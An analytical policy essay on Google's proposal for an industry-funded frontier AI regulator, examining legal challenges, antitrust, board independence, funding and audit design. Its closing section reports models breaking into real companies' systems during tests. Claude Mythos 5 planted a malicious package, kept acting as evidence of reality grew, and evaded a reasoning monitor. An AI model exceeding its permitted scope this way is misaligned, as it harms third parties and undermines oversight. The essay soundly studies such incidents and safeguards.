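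The "ultimate veto" in Google's description of a FARO might therefore not be enough. *Consumers' Research* suggests that a simple power to approve or reject may be enough, but the agency in that case could also revise the private company's figures. Congress could avoid the argument by copying the SEC's powers into a FARO statute.

Courts still disagree about whether the FTC has enough control over the Authority's enforcement. The Authority can open an investigation, impose a fine and sue in federal court without asking the FTC first. Someone it punishes can appeal to an FTC judge and then to the commission, and both consider the case afresh. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that this review comes too late, because penalties take effect immediately unless the FTC or its judge suspends them, and people may settle just to avoid further trouble. The Sixth Circuit had found the FTC's review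 sufficient in December 2025. It added that the FTC could make a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before acting, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

The Department of Justice defends the law with the example of a jockey who whips a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, and the FTC can check the decision by watching the same video. The government argues that the Authority has, in effect, only made a recommendation.

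Almost anyone can count the strokes of a whip. If a FARO decided that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, the agency would need access to the model, the right specialists and perhaps weeks of testing to reach its own view. It could borrow the FARO's experts, but they would be reviewing their own decision. A national laboratory with its own biologists would be a better source of help.

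Both sides have gone to the Supreme Court. Oklahoma and its allies petitioned in May 2026 after losing in the Sixth Circuit, and in August the federal government and the Authority each petitioned against the Fifth Circuit's decision. The government wants the Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case and hold Oklahoma's petition in the meantime. The petitions were still pending on 8 September, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Eighth Circuit also had to reconsider a horseracing case after *Consumers' Research*, and had not ruled again when the law firm Jones Walker reviewed the litigation after the June decision.

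Congress could try to avoid this problem by making the regulator more governmental, as it did with the PCAOB, but other limits would then apply. Courts have treated a corporation as part of the government when Congress created it for public purposes and kept the power to appoint most of its directors. People who hold significant power in such a body may count as federal officers, whom the President or another official must appoint as the Constitution requires. A FARO with industry representatives on its board would have trouble meeting that requirement.

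### When competitors agree on rules

Competitors who write rules together also risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, but they usually judge joint technical standards by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A shared test for dangerous capabilities would probably be legal, but an agreement to hold back new models is riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

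Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent all paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint focuses on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably in public. The subscribers argue that the companies thereby agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would reduce the value of a subscription.

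These are allegations, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Rivals can endorse the same idea on the same day without making one. But Amodei had seen the legal risk and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal rules but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs could use that remark as evidence of a plan to act together.

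Good intentions would not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it treated competition itself as the problem. The FTC likewise forced the American Medical Association, one of Google's models for the FARO, to stop using its ethics code to restrict doctors' advertising.

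Companies may legally campaign together for a law even if it would hurt their rivals, and the subscribers say they do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Google can therefore promote the FARO with little antitrust risk. The risk would be greater if the labs started one privately, before Congress had acted, and used it to agree on when to release models.

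A statute would reduce the antitrust risk, though not for everything the FARO did. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas dealers without giving the dealers a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court rejected a claim about fixed commissions because the SEC had power over them. The more closely an agency supervises a particular decision, the stronger the case for antitrust immunity. Congress could also write an explicit exemption. Google suggests that a FARO could solve "coordination problems" among AI companies, but its chapter on frontier AI does not mention antitrust.

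### What Google has not decided

Google published a policy paper, not a bill, so some gaps are natural. But several concern the powers that make FINRA and NERC regulators rather than voluntary associations.

Google asks federal policymakers to "consider" a FARO. Only a statute could bind a developer that refused to join, but Google does not say that Congress would have to pass one. It also does not say whether the supervising agency could rewrite the FARO's rules, or where a lab could appeal.

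Google says the FARO would "enforce" safety measures but does not mention fines, suspensions or any other penalties. FINRA can punish a broker by expelling it, which puts the broker out of business. An AI lab expelled from the FARO would instead be free of its rules, unless the law also barred nonmembers from releasing frontier models.

The FARO would be industry-funded, but Google gives no formula for the fees. If it cost $100 million a year and had five members, equal shares would be $20 million each. Google could easily afford that, but it might ruin a startup that had crossed the computing threshold by fine-tuning somebody else's model. Fees based on revenue, as at FINRA, would spare the startup, but the largest companies would pay for nearly everything, making the FARO's independence from them harder to protect. Congress could also base fees on computing power, much as NERC's charges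 follow electricity use, but then a lab that trained an equally dangerous model using less computing power would pay less.

The largest gap is the power to block a release. The FARO's check before a launch would rest on the lab's own attestation. Google doesn't say whether the FARO could reject that attestation, or what would happen if it turned out to be false.

If Congress did give the FARO power to stop a launch, the problem from Alpine's case would arise again. A two-month delay could erase much of a lab's lead over competitors before any official had reviewed the decision. Putting the FARO's order on hold during an appeal would protect the lab, but a dangerous model might be in public use before the appeal was over. NERC's 31-day wait would work badly for the same reason. It would be safer for the FARO to recommend a block and for the supervising agency to issue the order within a few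 days, but the agency would need enough experts of its own to make the decision.

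## Whether a regulator paid for by the AI companies could be independent

Google calls the FARO "independent", even though AI companies would pay for it and sit on its board. Independence can mean freedom from control by the companies being regulated, freedom from control by whoever is president, funding that nobody can cut off as a punishment, or the ability to get information without the companies' permission. Google's plan would partly protect the FARO from control by the companies and the government, but does little to secure its funding or its access to information.

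### What Google's plan provides

The FARO's board would combine independent directors and industry representatives. Google doesn't say which group would have the majority, who would choose the independent directors, or what ties to a lab would disqualify someone. Lab executives could therefore hold most of the seats. Market-rate salaries would make the staff slightly more independent, because people who already earn what a lab would pay them have less reason to please a future employer.

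The private board would offer some protection from the White House. Mark Thomas, a recent Harvard Law graduate who proposed a FINRA for AI two months before Google did, considers this one of its main advantages. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) notes that the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president has no such power over the directors of a private nonprofit. Thomas also describes how the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model after its release, which forced the company to disable it, and how the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

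But the secretaries of the three departments that Google suggests as supervisors all answer to the president. An administration that wanted to favor one lab couldn't fire the FARO's directors, but it could block their rules. It could also influence who worked on the most sensitive tests, because the government grants and revokes the security clearances that Google wants for FARO staff.

Industry fees would spare the FARO the annual budget fights in Congress. But the FARO would depend on the labs' goodwill unless a law fixed the fees, and Google doesn't ask for such a law.

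The weakest part of Google's plan is the regulator's access to information. A security clearance lets someone read government secrets, but it doesn't give them access to a lab's. Google says the FARO could address "information asymmetries", but its auditors would start from a predefined set of documents, and Google doesn't give the FARO a right to inspect a model whenever it wants. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, says that companies now grant outside testers access at their own discretion, under a nondisclosure agreement, for one release at a time. (It was written by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI advisor, and Kat Duffy.) Even if its directors were independent, a regulator on those terms could evaluate only what the labs chose to show it.

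### Expertise, pay and speed

Google begins its case for a private body by claiming that the people who understand frontier AI mostly work in the industry. Few critics dispute this, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy themselves consider expert testers the scarcest resource. But a regulator can hire former lab engineers without giving their old employers seats on its board. Gondwe objects that the same companies would supply the FARO's money, much of its knowledge and some of its directors.

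Thomas replies that full-time staff who report to the board will become loyal to the organization rather than to any one developer. That seems plausible for permanent staff, but less so for the employees Thomas wants the labs to lend to the committees that draft the rules. An engineer who expects to return to a lab next year has an obvious reason not to write a rule that would delay the lab's next model. Gondwe would limit movement between the FARO and the companies. Such limits would reduce the conflict of interest but raise the cost of hiring, since recruits would be giving up a lucrative return to industry.

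Google also argues that the government can't match industry pay. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so 100 would cost $100 million. No ordinary federal agency pays such salaries. Thomas concedes that Congress could let an agency pay that much, fund it through industry fees, and exempt it from the usual waiting periods for new rules. But Thomas says Congress has never given a direct regulator all three advantages.

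The PCAOB, which regulates auditors, is a close precedent. Congress allowed it to pay private-sector salaries without putting audit firms in charge of it. The argument about pay therefore supports letting the FARO operate outside the civil service, but it does little to show that the labs need seats on the board.

Speed is a better argument for industry involvement, because companies know about changes in their technology before anyone else does. But they may not want to replace a rule even when they know it is out of date. Thomas admits that if nobody puts pressure on a self-regulatory body, its best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop.

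The electricity industry provides an example. After cold weather caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, staff at NERC and its federal supervisor, FERC, recommended that power plants prepare better for winter. NERC issued only voluntary guidance. Another freeze in February 2021 cut power to millions of Texans, and state officials counted 246 deaths. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August, ten years after the warning. FERC could have ordered NERC to write a standard much earlier, so the government shares the blame for the delay.

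### How well federal supervision has worked

Google's proposal relies on federal oversight to restrain the companies' self-interest. Securities regulation has used the same approach for about 90 years, with mixed results.

Congress at first largely let the stock exchanges govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned", according to an August 2026 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Self-regulation had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions, and to change the rules itself.

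The best-documented failure came after that reform. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (William Christie and Paul Schultz, 1994) found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜.

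This habit was expensive for investors. If dealers use only even eighths of a dollar, every price is a multiple of 25 cents, so the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices is at least 25 cents. With odd eighths it could be 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 instead of $125.

The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to investigate and enforce its rules adequately, and that dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), the resulting order contained 14 undertakings, one of which required substantial board representation for the public and others from outside the industry.

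In self-regulation's favor, the SEC eventually stepped in and forced a reform. But neither it nor the NASD had stopped the problem before two finance professors exposed it using public data. A FARO's most important evidence would be confidential, so outsiders would have less chance of catching its mistakes. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims over the quotes, but no settlement could undo a biological attack. Thomas himself argues that AI regulation has to prevent harm because some of it would be irreversible.

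The Madoff fraud is weaker evidence against private regulators than it first appears, because the SEC missed it as well as FINRA. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's business over 16 years. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an essay that Google's paper cites, finds grounds for optimism in the case. Thomas argues that Madoff could hide among thousands of brokerage firms, while an AI regulator would have perhaps a dozen members to watch. This argument is only half convincing, because Madoff had chaired Nasdaq and was one of the best-known people in the business. Obscurity hardly explains why regulators missed the fraud, and his prominence may even have helped him.

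*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, has the best figures on FINRA's day-to-day performance. They analyzed FINRA's public records on advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. Previous offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found new ones in the industry within a year.

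Those numbers suggest that FINRA is better at recording misconduct than at removing repeat offenders. They don't show whether a government agency would have done better, because the United States has no second brokerage industry under direct federal regulation for comparison. According to Thomas, the SEC has repeatedly judged that the expertise, flexibility and low cost of self-regulation outweigh its weaknesses. But the SEC isn't neutral, because if FINRA disappeared, the SEC would have to find the money and staff to do FINRA's work, and FINRA's $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as the SEC's.

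The Cato Institute draws a different lesson from the same history. It fears that each failure will lead to closer supervision, until the private body is as slow as a government agency. Google wants the FARO to be both fast and closely supervised, but those two aims have conflicted in securities regulation. Cato proposes that private bodies do the testing while the government keeps the power to punish companies or suspend a model, or at least reviews such decisions before they take effect.

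### Labs policing one another

Thomas's strongest argument for industry involvement is that each lab might accept stricter rules if its competitors had to follow them too. A lab that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers, and it may then lose the investors it needs to pay for the next model. Thomas cites Anthropic, which abandoned a safety guarantee because rivals were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI, which shortened its safety testing. A body with compulsory membership could apply the same rules to every lab, and its members would want it to enforce them because none would want to be the only one complying.

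This explains why a lab might sincerely want regulation, and it counters critics' assumption that companies would use a FARO only to avoid rules. It is less reassuring about the content of the rules. Nasdaq dealers competed but still shared an interest in wide gaps between their buying and selling prices. Similarly, AI labs compete hard for customers but share an interest in short testing periods and confidential findings. They may also benefit from rules that newcomers find hard to follow.

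Thomas doubts that last danger because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance would add little to the barrier facing a new company. That is a good argument about a startup building such a model from scratch, but it doesn't apply to one that becomes a member only because it fine-tunes somebody else's model.

Under Thomas's design, companies that deploy open-weight models would have no vote in the self-regulatory organization. Its government supervisor would set their rules, which would at least stop their closed-model competitors from doing so. Thomas would also have the supervisor define "frontier developer", because existing members would have an interest in defining it to their own advantage. If the FARO rather than NIST wrote Google's capability test, the largest labs could help decide which of their competitors had to join.

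### Who would sit on the board

Gondwe wants people who represent the public interest to hold a majority on the FARO's board. Thomas wants independent directors to outnumber industry ones by two or three. FINRA's board has such a majority now. According to FINRA, the board has 12 seats for public members, 10 for industry members and one for its chief executive.

FINRA now wants to reverse that balance. Bureaucracy Times reports that on 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. On the smallest board allowed, the industry would have seven seats, the public five and the chief executive one. Industry members could also be the majority on several committees, including the nominations committee, but the audit committee would keep its public majority.

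FINRA argues that its situation has changed since 1996. It no longer owns Nasdaq, professional staff control enforcement decisions, and the SEC still supervises it. Selling Nasdaq did remove the conflict behind the odd-eighths scandal. But the proposal weakens the case for citing FINRA as proof that an industry-funded regulator can keep an independent board. The government ordered the public majority after that scandal, and 30 years later FINRA wants to give it up. If Congress created a FARO and wanted an independent majority, writing that requirement into the statute would be safer than leaving it to the bylaws.

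A majority of public representatives may not be enough to keep the board independent. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which the representatives' interests change until the board neglects public priorities. FINRA's board currently appoints its own public governors from a list that its nominating committee draws up. If the industry controlled that committee, it could nominate people who had no formal ties to a member firm but reliably agreed with the firms.

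Conflicts of interest would also be harder to define in AI. FINRA treats people as independent if they have no material business relationship with a member. A computer scientist with no contract with any lab might still hold shares in a chipmaker whose sales depend on the labs, or run a university group that relies on free computing from a cloud company. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so industry directors from different labs might not be independent of each other.

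Thomas has changed position on the industry seats. In April the plan was to give every member company a seat, but by July Thomas wanted member companies to elect a smaller number of directors, partly to keep the board manageable. If 12 labs each had a seat and independent directors outnumbered them by two, the board would need 26 members.

Thomas proposes that each candidate for an independent seat win majority support from both the industry directors and the independent directors already serving. The government supervisor could then veto the choice. This process should keep out incompetent candidates and political appointees, but it would also let the labs reject anyone they expected to be tough on them. It would not necessarily meet Gondwe's demand, because a retired investor with no AI holdings could be independent in Thomas's sense without representing the workers or local communities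 that AI affects. Wilkins (2026), another critic, calls in *Fear Itself* for workers and civil society to be included.

### Whose money pays for the tests

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities they were selling, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

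The comparison with rating agencies fits the annual audits in Google's plan better than it fits the FARO. A bank could choose among rating agencies, but a lab would have only one FARO, and if membership were compulsory, the lab couldn't threaten to leave. The audits are more worrying because Google suggests that labs "could also contract with independent auditors", so each lab would apparently choose and pay the firm that checks it. An auditor known to be strict might then lose clients, as a strict rating agency could. The FARO could prevent this by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund.

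The same problem would affect Cato's proposal for several specialized bodies, each under a different federal agency. Cato expects competition to produce better tests but acknowledges that companies might seek out the most lenient evaluator, so it wants the government to set minimum requirements.

Thomas proposes collecting the money from companies that provide computing power rather than from AI developers. The providers would pass the cost on to everyone who uses their machines, and the law would set a minimum and a maximum. No lab could then threaten to withhold its fee. But Google is both a lab and one of the largest providers of computing power, so the levy would reduce its influence less than that of a company that only rents computers.

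A fixed levy would also leave open what happens to fines. A regulator that keeps them has a reason to punish too much, but returning them to members weakens the punishment. Critics say FINRA has a conflict of interest in spending the fines it collects. FINRA (2026) reported that in March its board approved the allocation of the previous year's fines. Congress could avoid these problems by sending a FARO's fines to the Treasury.

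Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would go further and use only "neutral, non-industry money" to pay for defining what counts as safe and tested, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would protect the most important decisions from the labs' influence. But the neutral money would probably come from taxes or charitable foundations. Congress can cut a budget, and some of the largest donors to AI safety made their money in technology or own shares in AI companies.

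### One part of a larger system

Some critics object more to how much of AI regulation the FARO would handle than to its design. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) argues that a self-regulatory organization could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele wants to avoid locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

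Google could reply that it doesn't want the FARO to do everything either. Its plan leaves everyday AI to existing law, and Google says the FARO would not replace programs that give national security agencies early access to some models. But Google also wants the federal government, rather than the states, to lead on frontier AI. If Congress overrode state safety laws when it created the FARO, a body partly run by the labs might become the main check on their most dangerous models. Steele's condition would then not be met, even though many other AI laws remained.

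Barry Adams, the search consultant who told Brooker that Google was trying to secure a decent deal, also thought an American regulator would help the company abroad by giving Europe an example to follow. Google's motive is a reason to look closely at the powers Google left out, though it doesn't make the design bad. A company drafting its own regulation has little incentive to include the powers it least wants to face.

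Google's hopes abroad also depend on how independent the FARO appears. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Walker about the plan, suggests that other countries may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run solely by the US government (abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry. Both views could be right, since foreign governments might distrust both the White House and Google.

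### Safeguards that supporters and critics share

Supporters of the model accept more of this criticism than Google's paper does. Writing for CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, one supporter of a regulator modeled on the electricity industry's concedes that safety advocates will have "valid concerns" about capture and lax standards. In 2025, the Washington Examiner published a call to abolish FINRA and similar bodies as "opaque, unaccountable". Its *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that such a body might still suit AI, because the technology moves faster than federal rulemaking.

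Thomas and Gondwe disagree about much else, but both want funding secured by law and a board with a minority of industry members. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want guaranteed access. Thomas wants the regulator's staff to examine a lab's work from the selection of training data onward, including models the lab uses only internally.

Thomas also wants the supervising agency to be able to act when the private body doesn't. It could demand a rule by a deadline, write its own if the response was inadequate, and act against a lab directly. This is the best protection against a regulator that does nothing, but it works only if the agency has enough experts to notice the inaction. Google's "ultimate veto" would let the government stop a bad rule but wouldn't help if a needed rule was never written.

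Publicity would help in such cases because outsiders can complain about a problem only if they know it exists. Gondwe wants the public to see summaries of audit findings, with narrow exceptions for security risks and trade secrets. Thomas proposes strong protections for whistleblowers and suggests that Congress could correct FINRA's lack of transparency when it writes the law for an AI regulator. Google wants every final audit report to go to the FARO in confidence and doesn't propose a public summary.

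## What the regulator would check before a model is released

Google proposes four steps for checking frontier models. A developer would publish its own safety rules, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether it had followed them. Before releasing a major new model, the developer would declare to the FARO that it had followed the rules. Auditors could examine the models themselves once the FARO had adopted technical standards, but until then the FARO would rely mainly on developers' documents.

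### What a frontier AI framework contains

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it looks for dangerous abilities in its models and what it does when it finds them. Google wants every framework to set several levels of risk with matching safeguards, and to cover the security of unreleased model weights (the parameters), the response to serious incidents, and internal oversight. Most leading labs already have one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that do, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

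Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets out Google's own rules. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google added safeguards. A model reaches the cybersecurity level if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This version added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for some harms that would be significant but not severe.

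Before the first public release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to these critical levels. Each level has an alert threshold that a model should reach first. If a model reaches the threshold, Google's staff analyze the risk, with outside experts as needed, and plan a response. If it has reached the critical level itself, they also write a safety case, which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes as a detailed analysis demonstrating how Google has reduced the risks to a manageable level. An internal "governance function" must then accept the remaining risk before Google can release the model.

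An auditor could check much of this, such as whether Google ran the tests before the release date and whether a safety case exists. Other parts of the framework leave Google a lot of discretion. If a model sets off an alert but Google considers it still far from the critical level, Google may respond by moving the alert threshold. It may use weaker security than it recommends if it judges the weaker security adequate. It may also take into account that a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

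All of these exceptions can reasonably be defended. A badly set alarm needs adjusting, and withholding a model does little good if attackers can use another one. But when a rule leaves the decision to Google, an auditor could hardly ever find that Google had broken it. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, reviewed the April version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed the lower thresholds and stronger security but found the governance section thin because it doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. An auditor would need Google to identify "the appropriate governance function" before confirming that it had approved a model.

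The framework covers the danger that a model might undermine human control, which Google's proposed definition of a frontier model leaves out. A procedural audit of Google would therefore cover loss of control, but only because Google chose to include it in the framework. Google expects the framework to "evolve substantially" and doesn't propose that the FARO approve the changes.

### Passing the audit with a dangerous model

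A procedural audit checks whether a company followed its own published process, while a substantive audit checks whether the model meets an outside safety standard, so the same release can pass one and fail the other.

Suppose a lab promises in its framework to give each new model 50 hacking exercises, with an hour for each, and to add safeguards if the model solves more than 20. Its next model solves 15. The lab's release committee reads the results and approves the launch, and the lab attests to the FARO that it followed its framework. Months later, an auditor finds the test report and the committee's signed minutes, and the lab passes the audit.

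Now suppose the FARO has a standard that gives models a full day for each exercise, with the same limit of 20 solved. With the extra time, the model solves 31 and fails. Nobody at the lab lied or skipped a step. The lab's one-hour limit was too short, but the procedural auditor only had to check that the lab had kept to it. A full day is a reasonable allowance, since Anthropic reports that the test runs in which its Claude models broke into real systems lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

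The best reason to start with procedural audits is that they can begin before experts agree on what counts as safe. They would catch a lab that skipped its own tests to beat a competitor to market, and they would give labs a reason to keep the records a substantive auditor will need later. But they also reward modest promises, because a lab that commits to 200 demanding tests has many more ways to fail than one that promises "appropriate" testing. The FARO could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks. Google lists the subjects a framework should cover but doesn't say how strict the rules on each should be.

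The attestation is meant to cover the time between annual audits. If a lab released new models in February, June and October and had its audit in December, it would make three attestations before an auditor checked any of them. If the February attestation was false, people might use that model for ten months before anyone outside the lab found out. Google would also limit attestations to "materially new" models, a term it doesn't define.

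It is also unclear whether a lab could refuse the audit, which Walker called "voluntary". In the paper, developers "should" publish frameworks, "could" hire procedural auditors, "would" attest, and in the longer term "could be required" to submit their models to substantive audits. Google may mean that audits would be voluntary at first and compulsory once standards exist. If so, a lab could decline the audit in the early years, when nothing else in the FARO's process would test its attestation.

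### Three protections for companies

Google wants the audit rules to protect companies in three ways. First, auditors would work from a fixed set of documents, such as model cards, in which developers summarize a model's abilities and test results. This would make audits of different labs easier to compare and leave auditors with fewer secrets that could be stolen. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warned in a Council on Foreign Relations article that a body with access to every lab's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March someone had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models, and that in May attackers had tried to reach its internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

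The drawback is that the company writes the documents, so a reader can't evaluate evidence the company has left out. A careful reader can still find bad reasoning in them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated AI research, partly because of weaknesses in a survey on how people used the models.

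Anthropic moved in the opposite direction from Google's proposal in October, when it began giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. METR had extensive private data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor with only a model card would have had little basis for questioning Anthropic about the threshold.

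OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but complained that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. Security is a better reason to control what auditors take away than to limit what they see, since they could work on the lab's own machines and leave without copies.

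Google would also let a company respond to the auditor's findings and present a plan to fix any problems before the report became final. Auditors make mistakes, and the developer may be the first to notice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) improved part of their method in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* after hearing from Anthropic, but didn't change their conclusions. (Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, which is a much greater power than a chance to respond.) Advance notice also lets a lab close a security hole before a final report describes it.

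The final report might omit a fault because the lab had fixed it or promised to. The FARO might then never learn that a lab had made the same mistake three years in a row. Some faults can't be fixed afterwards. Running a skipped test after release, for example, does nothing for people the model has already harmed. The simplest solution is for the final report to record the original finding alongside the correction.

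The last protection is that final reports would go privately to the FARO. A report might reveal how to get around a model's safeguards or how a lab protects its weights, and publishing that would help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding errors in the evidence or using it to design better tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgments. Google's plan is vulnerable to that objection, because the FARO would be working on its substantive standards while keeping the audit reports from most of the scientists who could help.

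METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers a middle course. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. Readers can't check the reasoning, but they know what an outsider concluded and roughly how much is missing. The public audit summaries that Gondwe wants could be published on the same terms.

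### Break-ins during testing

In May 2026, Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, a firm that tests models for several leading labs, was running a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve information from a fictional company's computers. The fictional company happened to share its name with a real one, and the test environment was accidentally open to the internet. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two. It stopped when it identified the companies as real.

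Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

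Google said that Gemini had caused no damage and that it didn't consider the behavior misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Anthropic similarly first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures. It then re-ran its models from various points in the tests while changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning in the models. Gemini behaved better than Mythos 5, so Google may well be right. Still, Anthropic's change of mind is a good reason to have someone other than the developer judge the cause of such incidents, and Anthropic has brought in METR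 to investigate its own.

Google's scheme would have done little to prevent the break-ins, because they happened during testing, before a lab would have had to attest to anything. Google could also have run every evaluation in its framework and still had this problem, because a contractor had set up the test incorrectly.

An auditor would probably have missed the incidents too. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an auditor who read 100 randomly chosen runs would have about a 1% chance of finding an incident, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Even Anthropic, which had all its own records, reported only three incidents after first searching about 141,000 transcripts, then found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. It later extended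 the search to about 481 million transcripts.

Simpler checks could have worked, such as confirming before each run that the machines can't reach the outside world and that no fictional name belongs to a real organization. During the run, an automatic monitor could stop a model that tries to contact anything outside the exercise. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models offline during tests was a matter of "basic control measures".

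Procedural audits suit rules like these because an auditor can easily check whether a tester followed them. The FARO could write the rules, since Google wants it to maintain standards for testing models as well as for building and deploying them. But the rules would have to bind Irregular, a tester that would not belong to the FARO because only companies that develop frontier models would be members. The FARO could solve this by requiring its members to use testers that follow its rules.

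Irregular argues that keeping every model offline would make some tests less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed access in a July test and told the models that certain systems were off limits. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet in testing by the institute.

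Tests with internet access therefore need good monitors. Anthropic tried its new monitors on behavior like that in its incidents, and the ones that block actions as they happen worked reliably. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written that its targets were simulated.

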